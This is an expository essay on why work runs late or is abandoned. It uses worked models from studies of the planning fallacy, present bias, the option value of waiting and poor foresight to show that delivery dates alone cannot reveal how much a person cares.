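# Telling mistaken time estimates from preferences in late or unfinished work

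## What makes work late or leaves it unfinished?

People often finish work later than they said they would, and some of it they never finish. Psychologists have mostly studied this as an error in predicting time, while economists have mostly studied it as a matter of how people weigh effort today against later benefits. Both lines of research bear on what an observer can infer about a person's wishes from her late work. Suppose a consultant has a report due on day 20. She starts writing on the morning of day 15 and delivers on day 27. She may have cared about the deadline and thought five days would be enough, or she may have cared little about it and put other things first. The dates fit both explanations and at least four others.

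### The planning fallacy

The interpretation that she misjudged the time rests on the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own task to finish sooner than it does, even when similar past tasks ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named it in *Intuitive Prediction*, which they wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency. They remarked that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after long experience of missing their own schedules.

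Their explanation depends on the difference between two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the outline of the consultant's report, the data she already has and the free days in her diary. Distributional information is about the outcomes of similar cases, such as how long her last ten reports took. A planner who focuses on the first and neglects the second pictures the steps of this task and adds up the time she expects each to take. Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach, and later writers call it the inside view. The external approach, or outside view, starts from how long similar projects usually take.

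The inside view gives dates that are too early, rather than merely inaccurate, because a planner who goes through the job step by step judges each possible mishap improbable and leaves it out. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a building will be ready on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a one in ten chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is only about 35 percent. Kahneman and Tversky argued that adding some slack seldom fixes this, because people adjust too little from their initial figure.

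They acknowledged that wishful thinking sometimes contributes to the error. But planners often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, which gives them little reason to offer a date they don't believe.

### Working time and finishing dates

"Misjudging the time" can mean making a wrong duration estimate or a wrong completion forecast. A duration estimate is the amount of working time a person thinks a task needs. A completion forecast is the date by which she expects to finish, which also depends on when she starts and what else comes up. Suppose the consultant sincerely expected to deliver on day 20 but was late. She may have allowed five days of writing for a report that needed twelve, so both her estimate and her forecast were wrong. Or the report may have needed only five days, but a sick child and another client took up seven more. In that case her forecast was wrong but her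 duration estimate was right.

People seem to be less biased when they predict working time than when they predict finish dates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), drawing on their systematic review of studies of predicted working time, reported in *Time Predictions* that people had no general tendency to guess too low or too high. Predictions were typically off by 20 to 30 percent in either direction. But in software development, predictions for small tasks were unbiased or even too high, while projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20 percent. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, which are short and hold few surprises, so it may make people's predictions for ordinary jobs look more accurate than they are.

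Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) write in *Backward planning* that forecasts of when a task will be finished are more prone to optimism than forecasts of how long the work will take, because the finishing date also depends on interruptions, competing activities and procrastination. In their experiments, they asked participants to predict separately when they would start, how long they would work and when they would finish. Someone who sees only the consultant's dates doesn't have any of these predictions.

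People are more likely to start a job if they expect it to be quick, so the jobs they take on are disproportionately ones they underestimated. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of repainting kitchen cabinets. A person who expects the job to be long may never begin, whereas a person who expects it to be quick goes ahead. Overruns could therefore be common among the jobs people start, even if their estimates were right on average across all the jobs they considered.

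### A study of late theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predicted and actual submission dates for work that mattered a good deal to the people doing it. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis course at the University of Waterloo in Canada and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well, and as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates, so the result does not depend on the students' memory.

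| Forecast | Mean days predicted | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, about three weeks longer than the students' best guess. Even the worst-case forecasts were a week short on average, although that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The averages cover the 33 students who submitted. Four others had not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later, and the percentages count them as late.

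The averages do not show how lopsided the errors were. Many students missed their best guess by no more than five or ten days, hardly anyone finished well ahead of it, and a few ran very late. The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The study cannot show where the extra weeks went, because Buehler and colleagues asked for a date and not for hours of work. A student who correctly estimated the hours of writing left, but lost two weeks to other courses, looks the same in the data as one who badly underestimated the writing.

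The thesis course set no external deadline, so "late" here means later than the student's own forecast, which is different from missing a due date. In a second study by Buehler and colleagues, 62 students had coursework with an outside deadline, due in 12.9 days on average. They forecast that they would finish in 5.9 days and reported finishing in 11.0. Four in five met the deadline, but only 38.7 percent met their own forecast. The consultant's case is nearly the reverse, because her client knows that she missed the deadline but doesn't know what she forecast. If she privately expected to finish on day 27 all along, her forecast was exactly right even though the work was late.

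The size of the effect varies a great deal. In a third study by Buehler and colleagues, students finished a school assignment only about a day later than they had expected (7.1 days against 6.0). Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2025), in *Time's Influence*, reviewed 25 empirical studies of the planning fallacy, a term they use broadly to cover money, energy and risk as well as time. They treat the tendency as established and describe what strengthens or weakens it, such as how distant a task seems and whether people break it into parts, but they do not calculate an average effect across the studies. Studies have found optimism about finishing dates in schoolwork, household jobs and professional projects, but there is no standard overrun that one could subtract from the consultant's seven late days to see what remains.

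### Other ways to arrive at day 27

A mistaken estimate here means a sincere estimate of how long work will take, or when it will be finished, that turns out to be too optimistic. The consultant believed five days would be enough, but cleaning the data alone took six.

Low priority is a preference. The person gives finishing, or finishing on time, little weight compared with other uses of her time, or in the extreme case no weight at all. Suppose the consultant knows that the report needs five days of work and that the client will not open it before the end of the month, and she spends the other seven days on her garden. She is a week late even though her estimates are right. A person's planned lateness is the delay past the deadline that she would accept if her estimates were right, which in this case is a week. The consultant may still think the report worthwhile, but she valued a week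 of gardening more than being on time.

Present bias sits somewhere between these two. It is an extra weight on costs and rewards that fall now, and it makes people put off tasks that they themselves wish they would do sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, use a standard economic formula for it. Up to a change of scale, a person values the present and the periods after it as

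U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is her well-being now and u₁, u₂ and so on are her well-being in later periods. The factor δ is ordinary impatience, which treats every further day of waiting alike. The factor β applies to everything that is not now. If β is 1 there is no present bias; if it is below 1, the present gets a premium.

Suppose β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. By the evening of day 18 the consultant has a full draft and only needs to check the figures, which will take one day and 10 units of effort. Each day she postpones the checking loses her goodwill worth another 2 units later on. On day 15, all of this is still in the future, so checking on day 19 counts as 0.7 × 10 = 7 units and checking on day 20 counts as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. She therefore plans to check on day 19. But when day 19 comes, checking that day counts as the full 10 units, while waiting until day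 20 still counts as 8.4. She postpones the work because the effort is now immediate and no longer discounted, although she has learned nothing new about the report and values the client's goodwill as much as before.

If the consultant is naive, meaning that she does not foresee her own present bias, she makes the same calculation each morning and puts off the checking, sure that she will do it tomorrow. She would never finish if nothing changed. On day 26 the client threatens to cancel, which raises the burden of one more day's delay from 2 units to 5. The burden of waiting is now 0.7 × (10 + 5) = 10.5, more than the 10 units of effort needed to do the checking today, so she does it and delivers on day 27.

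Economists call a person sophisticated if she correctly foresees her own bias. She has the same β of 0.7 and feels the same temptation on day 19, but she knows that she will feel it again on day 20. A delay of three days would cost her 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, which is more than the cost of doing the work at once, so she finishes the checking by day 21 at the latest. Partial naivete is enough to undo this. If she knows that she is biased but takes her β to be 0.8, she always expects to do the work within two days. That wait would cost her at most 9.8, so she keeps waiting, just as the fully naive person does. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a person with any degree of naivete, however slight, will procrastinate severely in some circumstances.

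β describes what the consultant wants at each moment, whereas naivete is a false belief about what she will do. A naive procrastinator therefore makes a completion forecast that is too optimistic, even if her duration estimate is exact.

Unexpected demands on a person's time can produce much the same behaviour without present bias. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2020) models a person who divides a set of tasks between two days, where each day's burden grows with the square of its workload. With ten tasks and nothing else expected, she plans five for each day. Then her car breaks down on the first day and takes up as much time as four tasks would. The least burdensome plan is now three tasks that day and seven the next, which makes both days equally heavy. She is right to postpone two tasks, though a procrastinator might do the same.

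A sensible forecast can fail because of bad luck, such as a car breakdown. But if someone regularly plans as though nothing will come up, her completion forecast is mistaken in the way that Kahneman and Tversky described. Even if she could not have predicted the breakdown, she could have known that something usually goes wrong.

People can forget work even when their time estimate was good and they strongly want to finish. On day 18 the consultant sends a colleague a question, sets the draft aside until the answer comes, and does not think of it again until day 26. It would take separate evidence to show that she would have remembered the draft if she had really cared about it.

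Alternatively, she may never have believed in day 20. She may have named it to win the contract, expecting day 27 from the start. Buehler and colleagues note that the promoters of large public works may deliberately understate cost and time to get a project approved. Anyone who takes such a promise at face value will mistake it for a failed forecast. The promise shows that she wanted the contract more than she minded breaking her word, but it is little evidence of how much she cared about the report itself.

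More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A consultant who underestimates the writing by three days and then puts off the dull final part for four is also a week late.

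## Why can lateness alone not show how much someone cares?

A small model, made up for illustration, shows where an observer gets stuck. A report is due on day T and really needs d days of work, but the consultant expects it to need d̂ days. Before she starts, she decides how late she is willing to deliver. Every day by which she postpones the start is worth b to her, because she can spend it on something else. Planning to be x days late costs her (c/2)x², so each extra day late hurts more than the one before. Her net gain from planning to be x days late is

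bx − (c/2)x²

The gain is largest when the benefit of one more day of postponement equals the loss from it, or b = cx, so her planned lateness is b/c. A high b/c means being on time is a low priority for her compared with the other things she could do.

By her own reckoning she has to start d̂ days before she wants to finish, on day T + b/c − d̂. But the work takes d days, so she finishes on day T + b/c + (d − d̂). Subtracting T leaves her actual lateness:

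L = b/c + (d − d̂)

The term b/c comes from her preferences and the term in brackets is the error in her duration estimate, but the client sees only the total.

### Two consultants with the same dates

Suppose that the report is due on day 20 (T = 20) and takes 12 days to write (d = 12). Ana thinks it will take six days and would accept being one day late. Ruth knows it will take twelve and would accept being seven days late. Ana plans to finish on day 21 and Ruth on day 27, so both start on day 15.

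| | Ana | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Planned lateness, b/c | 1 day | 7 days |
| Duration estimate, d̂ | 6 days | 12 days |
| Start | day 15 | day 15 |
| Finish | day 27 | day 27 |
| Lateness if c doubles | 6.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Lateness if the estimate is correct | 1 day | 7 days |

If the stakes of being late double, planned lateness halves. That takes 3.5 days off Ruth's delay but only half a day off Ana's, because most of Ana's delay came from a mistaken time estimate. If a colleague tells them both how long such reports take, Ana's delay shrinks to a day and Ruth's stays at seven, since she already knew. Experimenters can change the stakes or the information and see how each delay changes, but the client has seen only one report under one set of terms.

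The difference matters to the two women. If c is 1, then b is 1 for Ana and 7 for Ruth. They would have had to start on day 8 to deliver on day 20. By starting later, each gained seven free days but lost 24.5 for being seven days late. The free days were worth 7 to Ana, leaving her 17.5 worse off than if she had been on time, and 49 to Ruth, leaving her 24.5 better off. A warning on day 8 would therefore have been useful only to Ana.

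Ana and Ruth are only two of the possibilities. A start on day 15 implies that b/c = d̂ − 5, and any values of b/c and d̂ that satisfy this equation give the same dates. At one extreme, a consultant expected five days of work and meant to finish exactly on time. Another expected fourteen days, was content to be nine days late, and finished two days ahead of her own plan. Watching the same consultant write fifty identical reports wouldn't narrow the possibilities, because each report would give the same equation.

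Even an observer who knew d̂ could infer only the ratio b/c. A planned lateness of seven days fits both someone who hardly minds being late and has little else to do, and someone who minds a great deal but has a dying parent to visit. If c is close to zero, planned lateness has no limit and the person never writes the report.

The formula simplifies by assuming that the consultant works without a break once she has started, that nothing else comes up, that she has no present bias, and that her estimate does not depend on how much she cares (in practice, someone who cares little may not bother to estimate properly). It also assumes that she never speeds up midway, which is the least realistic assumption. On the evening of day 21, Ana still has six days of work left and would rather give up a free day than be another day late, so she would happily pay for help or work through the weekend. Ruth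 is exactly on schedule. An observer in the room might notice this difference, but someone who has only the dates might not, because if Ana rushed and delivered on day 24, her dates would match those of a consultant who knew her report needed nine days and planned to be four days late.

### Filling the gap with an assumption

In the model, the available data could not single out one explanation, even in unlimited quantity. This is called an identification problem, and it extends well beyond late reports. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) points out that observed choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists have commonly dealt with this by assuming what people expect. Manski recommended asking people to state their expectations as probabilities instead.

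In the model, an observer who assumes that people estimate correctly sets d̂ at 12 and concludes that both Ana and Ruth planned to be seven days late, which is true of Ruth but badly wrong about Ana. If he instead assumes that everybody wants to be on time, he sets b/c at 0 and concludes that both women expected five days of work. That is nearly right about Ana but wrong about Ruth. Any late report is consistent with either assumption, so late reports alone cannot show him that he is wrong.

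### The option value of waiting

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved that richer data would not help, at least for present bias, even if it included the exact day on which each of many thousands of people completes the same task.

In their model, a person can do a task once, on any day up to a deadline, and faces a known penalty if she never does it. Each morning she learns how much of a burden or benefit doing it that day would be. She doesn't know this for later days, but she knows how likely each level of burden or benefit is, and those chances are the same every day. So even if she has no tendency to procrastinate, she has a reason to wait, because tomorrow may be easier. The gain from waiting for this reason is called the option value of waiting.

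Suppose Clara has an expense claim due in three days. Each day has a 25 percent chance of being quiet, a 25 percent chance of being ordinary and a 50 percent chance of being busy. Filing takes her 1 unit of effort on a quiet day, 5 on an ordinary day and 10 on a busy one, and she has no present bias. On day 3 she has to file regardless. On day 2, waiting would mean 6.5 units of effort on average, so she files if the day is quiet or ordinary. On day 1 she still has two chances of a better day, so waiting would mean only 4.75 units on average, and she files only if the day is quiet. If she has not already filed, her chance of filing is 25 percent on day 1, 50 percent on day 2 and 100 percent on day 3.

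This rise towards the deadline is general. Heidhues and Strack write the value of waiting on day t as vₜ, and the person does the task if today's payoff y is better than that. For someone who foresees her own present bias,

vₜ = βδ · Pr(y > vₜ₊₁) · E[y | y > vₜ₊₁] + δ · Pr(y ≤ vₜ₊₁) · vₜ₊₁

Tomorrow she will either do the task, if the payoff is good enough, or wait again. The term for waiting again has no extra β because vₜ₊₁ already contains it. Heidhues and Strack use a version of this equation that allows for naivete to prove that the value of waiting never rises as the deadline approaches, for any β, δ or degree of naivete. She becomes less choosy because fewer days remain on which a better payoff could turn up.

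A last-minute rush is poor evidence of procrastination, because people without present bias also become more likely to act as a deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack mention earlier research that nonetheless classified people as procrastinators if they chose a health plan close to the deadline.

### Fitting any preferences to the same dates

Dina has a β of 0.7, and filing on an ordinary day costs her 3 units instead of 5. On day 2, waiting would cost her 6 units on average, which counts as only 4.2 because the effort comes later, so she files if the day is quiet or ordinary. On day 1, waiting would cost 4 units on average, which counts as 2.8, so she files only if the day is quiet. Her chances of filing on days 1, 2 and 3 are 25, 50 and 100 percent, the same as Clara's, whether or not she foresees her own bias.

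If filing on an ordinary day cost Dina 5 units, as it does Clara, her behaviour would reveal her present bias. On day 2, waiting would count as only 4.55, so she would put the claim off if the day was ordinary, and her chance of filing that day would drop to 25 percent. Because her actual costs are lower and the observer doesn't see them, the observer can't detect her present bias from when she files.

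Heidhues and Strack's main theorem shows that this works for any series of completion probabilities that lie strictly between 0 and 1 and never fall as the deadline approaches. For any such series, and any β, δ and penalty for leaving the task undone, some distribution of daily payoffs makes a person who fully foresees her present bias behave in exactly that way. They prove nearly the same result for a person who does not foresee it at all, but the theorems do not cover someone who partly foresees it.

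For the person who foresees her bias, the proof builds the distribution step by step. Each day the person becomes willing to accept a slightly worse payoff than the day before. Heidhues and Strack place a payoff at each of these thresholds and give it a probability equal to that day's rise in the chance of completion. In the expense claim, for example, the ordinary day has a probability of one quarter because the chance of completion rises from 25 to 50 percent between day 1 and day 2. They then choose the sizes of the payoffs so that the person switches on the right days, which for someone who foresees her bias means solving a set of linear equations.

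The theorem holds for any penalty, so completion dates alone cannot show how much someone cares about finishing. Two people can have the same completion dates even if leaving the task undone would be a disaster for one and a nuisance for the other, provided that their daily costs differ to match. For example, if a person's costs and penalty all double, she still does everything on the same day as before, although twice as much is at stake.

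Heidhues and Strack give a more realistic example, in which a driver has thirty days to pay a parking fine and the penalty for not paying is 5 units. One driver has no present bias, and her median effort of paying on a given day is about 2.7 units. Another has a β of 0.8 and foresees it, and her median effort is about 1.6 units, with a wider spread. Each has about a 73 percent chance of paying on the last day if she hasn't already, and their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. An observer would need data on a very large number of fines to notice the difference, and would also have to know the general shape of the distribution of effort.

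### How much the assumed distribution matters

Researchers who estimate β from completion dates usually assume a shape for the payoff distribution, often for mathematical convenience. To test how much this matters, Heidhues and Strack modeled a person with no present bias who has five days to do a task. Her payoffs are spread evenly over a range (a uniform distribution). They imagined an analyst who knows the mean and standard deviation of her payoffs, her exact probability of finishing on each day, and δ. The analyst has to guess only the shape of the distribution.

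| Shape the analyst assumes | Estimated β if she is naive | Estimated β if she foresees her bias |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The true β is 1 in every row. An analyst who used the extreme value distribution, a common choice in this kind of work, would report severe present bias in someone who has none. Choosing the best-fitting of the four wrong distributions would not remove the error, because the normal distribution fits almost perfectly and still gives a β of 0.82.

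Even with 30 or 60 days of data, the analyst still estimates β to be well below 1. In a variant where the person is naive and has a true β of 0.9, the estimates move further from that value as days are added.

The analyst can learn more by also observing, at the end of each day, what the remaining task is worth to the person. For a tax return, this is the most she would pay to have someone else file it at once, with no effort on her part. As the deadline approaches, this value should change quickly if she is waiting for an easier day, because her chances are running out, and more slowly if she is putting off the effort. Heidhues and Strack show how to calculate which values of β and δ are consistent with such data, for a person who foresees her bias and values money in proportion to its amount.

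The gain is limited. In the five-day example, with δ correctly set at 1, any β from 0.82 to 1.28 still fits, which includes marked present bias, no bias and the opposite of present bias. With twenty days, β can be determined almost exactly, but if the analyst doesn't know δ, a β of 0.84 is still possible. Few clients could collect such data about a consultant, because they would have to ask her every evening what she would pay to be rid of the report.

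### From present bias to wrong estimates

Heidhues and Strack's theorem is about present bias, not the planning fallacy. Nobody in their model underestimates how long a task takes. The task fits into one day, and the person knows exactly how likely easy and hard days are.

Part of it still applies. If an observer cannot recover β when he knows that the person's expectations are correct, he cannot recover it when they might be wrong, because he has more explanations to rule out and no new data. A more general theorem, about agents who may be irrational in any way, points to the same conclusion. Wrong expectations can also produce the same behavior as present bias. Emma has the same costs as Clara and no present bias, but she believes that half of all days are quiet and only a quarter are busy. On day 2 she expects waiting to cost 4.25 units, so she puts the claim off if the day is ordinary.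 Her chances of filing are 25, 25 and 100 percent. Dina's would be the same if an ordinary day cost her 5 units. In this case, even an observer who knew the true cost of every kind of day could not tell a woman who overweights today's effort from one who is too hopeful about tomorrow.

Emma estimates the work correctly but overestimates her free time, so her completion forecast is too optimistic. Ana's duration estimate is wrong. In both cases the observer has the same problem as with Clara and Dina, because a quantity he cannot see can offset a difference in preferences.

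### Several deadlines, or none

Parking fines in New York increase at each of several dates, which might give an observer more evidence. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) tested this idea with numerical examples in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*. In one example, the deadlines fall on days 20, 40 and 60, and missing each adds a penalty of 20. For a person without present bias, the chance of paying rises up to each deadline and drops just after it. Present bias (β = 0.8) lowers the chance throughout but doesn't change this pattern. When they then reduced the highest possible effort cost from about 1,500 to about 1,100, the biased person's curve almost matched the unbiased person's.

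The two curves differ, so an analyst with enough data could in principle tell them apart. Heffetz and colleagues think the difference is too small to detect in practice, even though they made the task easier by assuming a simple formula for effort costs. They give examples but no proof, so a different set of deadlines might make the difference easier to detect.

Heffetz and colleagues were slightly more hopeful about detecting forgetting. If the task quickly slips people's minds, the chance that someone pays can fall from one day to the next when the deadline is far off, which neither present bias nor the option value of waiting would produce in a single person. But the average chance can also fall in a mixed group where nobody has forgotten, because conscientious drivers pay in the first few days and those who remain are slower. They recommend looking for changes that act through only one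 cause of delay, such as a shift in the date of a reminder letter, which should matter only to people who had forgotten.

Many tasks have no deadline at all, and there present bias can look exactly like caring less. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, model a task that earns a fixed reward V some time after completion. Its effort cost drifts up and down at random, and the person acts once the cost falls below a threshold. For someone without present bias, the threshold is a constant fraction of the reward. For someone who has a present bias and foresees it, Hyndman and Bisin prove that the threshold is the same fraction of βV. (The proof treats "now" as lasting only an instant.)

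With the figures they use for volatility and impatience, and ignoring the short wait for payment, the fraction is about 0.34. If the reward is 10, an unbiased person acts when the cost falls to about 3.4. A person with a β of 0.8 waits until it falls to about 2.8, and so does an unbiased person whose reward is only 8. An observer couldn't tell these two people apart by when they act. An observer who ignored present bias would conclude that the biased person valued finishing a fifth less than she does. The error is worse for someone who doesn't foresee her bias, because in this model she never does the task unless it costs nothing, so she might look indifferent to a reward that she values at 10.

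Hyndman and Bisin think that a deadline makes present-biased people easier to identify. In their model, a naive person waits until the last moment and then acts only if the cost is below βV, and people who foresee their bias also cluster at the deadline. This is compatible with Heidhues and Strack's result because the two models make different assumptions. Heidhues and Strack assume that the observer knows nothing about how costs are distributed, while Hyndman and Bisin assume that costs change gradually and in a particular way. An observer can treat the clustering as a sign of present bias only if he is confident that costs do change that way.

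Whether a person would ask for an earlier deadline to keep herself in check is an imperfect test of present bias, because her answer also depends on how the difficulty of the task varies from day to day. Heidhues and Strack show that when each day's difficulty is independent of the last, even someone who knows she is present-biased never wants a shorter deadline, because it would leave her fewer chances of an easy day. In Hyndman and Bisin's simulations, where the difficulty drifts over time, people who knew they were present-biased chose a binding deadline for about 44 percent of the combinations of parameters. So a consultant who turns down an earlier deadline may still be present-biased, and may know it.

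### Poor foresight that looks like impatience

Even perfectly patient people can appear to care little about the future if they foresee it poorly. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) give the example of a driver who notices a pothole ahead, thinks it is small and hits it at speed. Her speed doesn't show that a delay of a few seconds made her indifferent to the damage.

In their model, a person judges a future event by imagining it. What she imagines is right on average but contains random error, and the error grows with distance in time. Being sensible, she does not fully trust it and shifts her judgement towards what is typical of such events. If typical events have a value of zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, then an event that is really worth u seems to her, on average, to be worth

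u / (1 + αt)

where α is the variance of the error for one period, divided by the variance of the true values. This is a standard formula for impatience, though she has no impatience at all. If α is 0.1, a benefit ten days away seems half as large as it is.

She will also change her mind as present-biased people do. If she is asked to choose between 10 units today and 15 units in ten days, she takes the 10, because the 15 seems worth only 7.5. If she had been asked thirty days earlier, she would have chosen the 15, because it seemed worth 3 then and the 10 seemed worth 2.5. Her preferences didn't change, but she could judge the two rewards better as they came closer. She doesn't want to commit to a choice in advance, because she would give up the chance to use that better information. A naive present-biased person doesn't want to commit either, so an observer can't tell the two apart by their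 unwillingness to commit.

Gabaix and Laibson predict that if poor foresight is to blame, an observer should see people act more patiently in fields they know well and when they have time to think. They cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which some participants had an hour to consider how to divide a task between the present and a later date. The measured discount rate of these participants was 16 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided at once. This fits poor foresight, though an hour's pause might also let a temptation fade.

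Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found more direct evidence that mistakes can look like impatience. They asked 500 people to value a set of delayed payments and a set of payments that involved no delay, and randomized which set came first. One payment without delay, for example, was $50 "shrunk" by 4 percent twelve times, or about $30.60, paid immediately. Since each of these payments had a correct value, any other answer was an error. People undervalued amounts that shrank a few times and overvalued amounts that shrank many times, the same pattern they showed for real delays. Even though the shrinking payments involved no delay, fitting the standard formula to people's answers about them gave a β of 0.85, which most economists would read as clear evidence of present bias.

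The study is about money and arithmetic, so it doesn't show how often misjudgement makes a report late. Enke and colleagues found that present bias can still be measured without confusing it with misjudgement, by comparing a choice between an early and a late payment with the same choice moved further into the future. But this method needs a set of carefully matched choices, and a delivery date reflects only one choice.

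Poor foresight also affects the planned lateness in the model at the beginning. Suppose that Ruth's estimate of twelve days was right, but she expected the consequences of a late report to be only half as bad for her as they would be, because the client's anger was still weeks away and hard to picture. She planned to be seven days late, but would have planned to be only 3.5 days late if she had foreseen the consequences in full. Her duration estimate and completion forecast were both correct, and she delivered on the day she intended, but a client who judged by her plan would still underestimate how much she minded the consequences.

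## What do overcommitment and giving up halfway reveal?

Someone who starts a task and then drops it has made at least two decisions, whereas a delivery date reflects a single plan. Each decision puts a bound on how much the finished work could be worth to her.

Suppose Nora starts translating her grandmother's memoir, expecting it to take five days. After five days she has done the easy chapters and found that the rest is in dialect. She now thinks she has seven days of work left, and she stops. Let v be the value she puts on a finished translation, measured as the most days she would work to get it. She started when she believed the work would take five days, so v is more than 5. She stopped when she believed finishing would take seven more, so v is less than 7. The five days she has already worked do not count in the second comparison, because she cannot get them back.

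5 < v < 7

She must have cared at least a little about the translation she abandoned, because she would not have begun it if v were zero. But an observer who knows that the job takes twelve days in all would be wrong to infer that she valued it at more than twelve, because she would have turned it down if she had expected it to take that long.

The days on which she kept working can narrow the range. If she already thought on the third evening that six days remained, and still went back to work the next morning, then v is more than 6.

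The two limits can contradict each other. If Nora had stopped when she thought only three days remained, v would have to be both more than 5 and less than 3. A mistaken time estimate alone can explain why she quit only if she thought the remaining work would take longer than she had first expected the whole task to take. Otherwise, something else must have changed, or one of the two decisions had another motive.

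The calculation requires Nora's estimates at both moments, which an observer rarely has. Like planned lateness in the earlier model, v is a ratio. It compares the translation with whatever else she could do with a day.

### When the limits fail

The lower limit applies only if Nora started in order to finish. If her mother asked for the translation and Nora began it to please her, starting it shows that she valued her mother's goodwill, and v could be zero. She might also enjoy the first chapters for their own sake.

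Or she may have started in order to find out how hard the job was. Suppose v is 5 and she thinks the translation will take either two days or twelve, with equal chances, and that one day's work will show which. On average she expects finishing to take seven days, more than the translation is worth to her. But if it turns out to be the short job, she will finish it and come out three days ahead, and if it is the long one, she will stop after losing one day, so starting gains her a day on average. If she quits after the first day, she has made no error, and her decision to start didn't imply that v was at least seven.

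The upper limit assumes that a day is worth the same to her throughout. If, on the sixth morning, a client offers her work that makes each day twice as valuable, the seven remaining days are worth as much to her as fourteen were before. An observer can then conclude only that v is less than 14 of the old days.

Reluctance to quit distorts the evidence in the other direction. People sometimes carry on because they hate to waste effort they have already put in, which economists call a sunk cost. If v is 6 and Nora continues for this reason with seven days left, an observer will wrongly conclude that v is above 7. If she eventually stops, her decision still sets a valid upper limit on v, because her reluctance was pushing her to continue.

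Present bias changes the limits only slightly, provided that she actually decides to give up. With a β of 0.7 and no other impatience, she discounts everything except the current day's work, and the limits move from 5 and 7 to about 5.4 and 7.4. Present bias causes more trouble when she makes no such decision and plans every day to go back to the translation tomorrow.

### Paying to begin and never finishing

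O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, showed how someone can put real effort into a valuable project and leave it unfinished for ever while always intending to finish it. Their project has no deadline and two stages, each requiring one day of effort. It yields nothing until the second stage is complete, and then a benefit of v every day (unlike in Nora's case, where v is not a daily benefit).

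Consider a naive person who has finished the first stage, and ignore ordinary impatience. If the second stage costs k, putting it off until tomorrow saves her (1 − β)k as she feels it now, but loses one day of benefits, which she values at βv. She does the work today only if

k < βv / (1 − β)

If k is larger than that, she puts the work off every day, as the naive consultant did with her checking. The same limit applies to the cost of the first stage.

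O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of a twelve-hour job that a person can work on for at most eight hours a day. Suppose each hour takes one unit of effort, β is 0.7 and the finished job brings 3 units a day. The limit is then 7 hours, and what happens depends on how she divides the hours.

| Schedule | Total effort as it feels on the first day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, then 8 | 9.6 | starts but never finishes |
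| 6 hours, then 6 | 10.2 | finishes |
| 8 hours, then 4 | 10.8 | never starts |

If she can choose, she picks the first schedule, because it leaves the most work for later. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove the general result that letting naive people arrange their own effort makes them more likely to start and less likely to finish.

The job is worth a great deal to her, since its benefits within a week would come to 21 units, well over the cost of the whole twelve hours. An observer who applied the reasoning about Nora would be badly wrong to conclude that the finished job was worth less to her than eight hours of work. The model sets no upper limit on how much effort a naive person might spend on a project she never completes, and people who are only partly naive can fare worst of all. Their partial insight may be enough to get them to start a job that a fully naive person would never begin,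 but not to get them through the second stage.

Someone whose preferences never change can still finish some of several identical projects and abandon others. Suppose the same woman has three of these jobs, each with four hours of work in the first stage and eight in the second. While all three are unfinished, waiting a day delays the benefits of all three, so she does the work. After she finishes the first two jobs, waiting a day delays only the third job's benefits, and she puts off its last eight hours indefinitely. Anyone comparing the three jobs would naturally think she cared least about the third.

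O'Donoghue and Rabin also consider a graduate student looking for a dissertation topic. Trying out a topic takes 20 units of effort and reveals how good it is, and writing it up takes another 95. The student's present bias is slight, with a β of 0.99. She tries between 15 and 16 topics on average before choosing one, and then has only a 48 percent chance of finishing the dissertation. In her own long-run view, the finished dissertation would be worth about a hundred times the effort of writing it up.

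In this model, only people who have present bias and don't fully foresee it start a project and leave it unfinished. But the model also assumes that people know exactly how much effort each stage takes. Nora had no present bias and gave up because she learned something. Her intention after the work stops could distinguish her from the naive procrastinator, since Nora has dropped the translation while the procrastinator still expects to finish hers tomorrow.

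### Ordinary impatience and abandonment

O'Donoghue and Rabin leave ordinary impatience, measured by the long-run discount factor δ, out of much of their analysis. Akagi and Kurashima (2026) include it in *Delta Matters* to find out which combinations of β and δ lead people to give up midway.

In their model, a person has a fixed number of days to reach a goal and gets a reward only if she reaches it. Doing a lot in one day is disproportionately tiring. Each day she works out anew the least burdensome way to reach the goal from where she is, then does that day's part.

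Suppose she has two days to write six pages, and writing n pages in a day takes n² units of effort. The reward is 30, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. On the first day, she prefers to write two pages that day and four the next. That feels like 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12 units of effort, for a reward that feels like 15, so she writes two pages. On the second day, the other four pages take 16 units of effort and the reward still feels like 15, so she gives up. Writing three pages a day would have taken 18 units in all, for a reward of 30.

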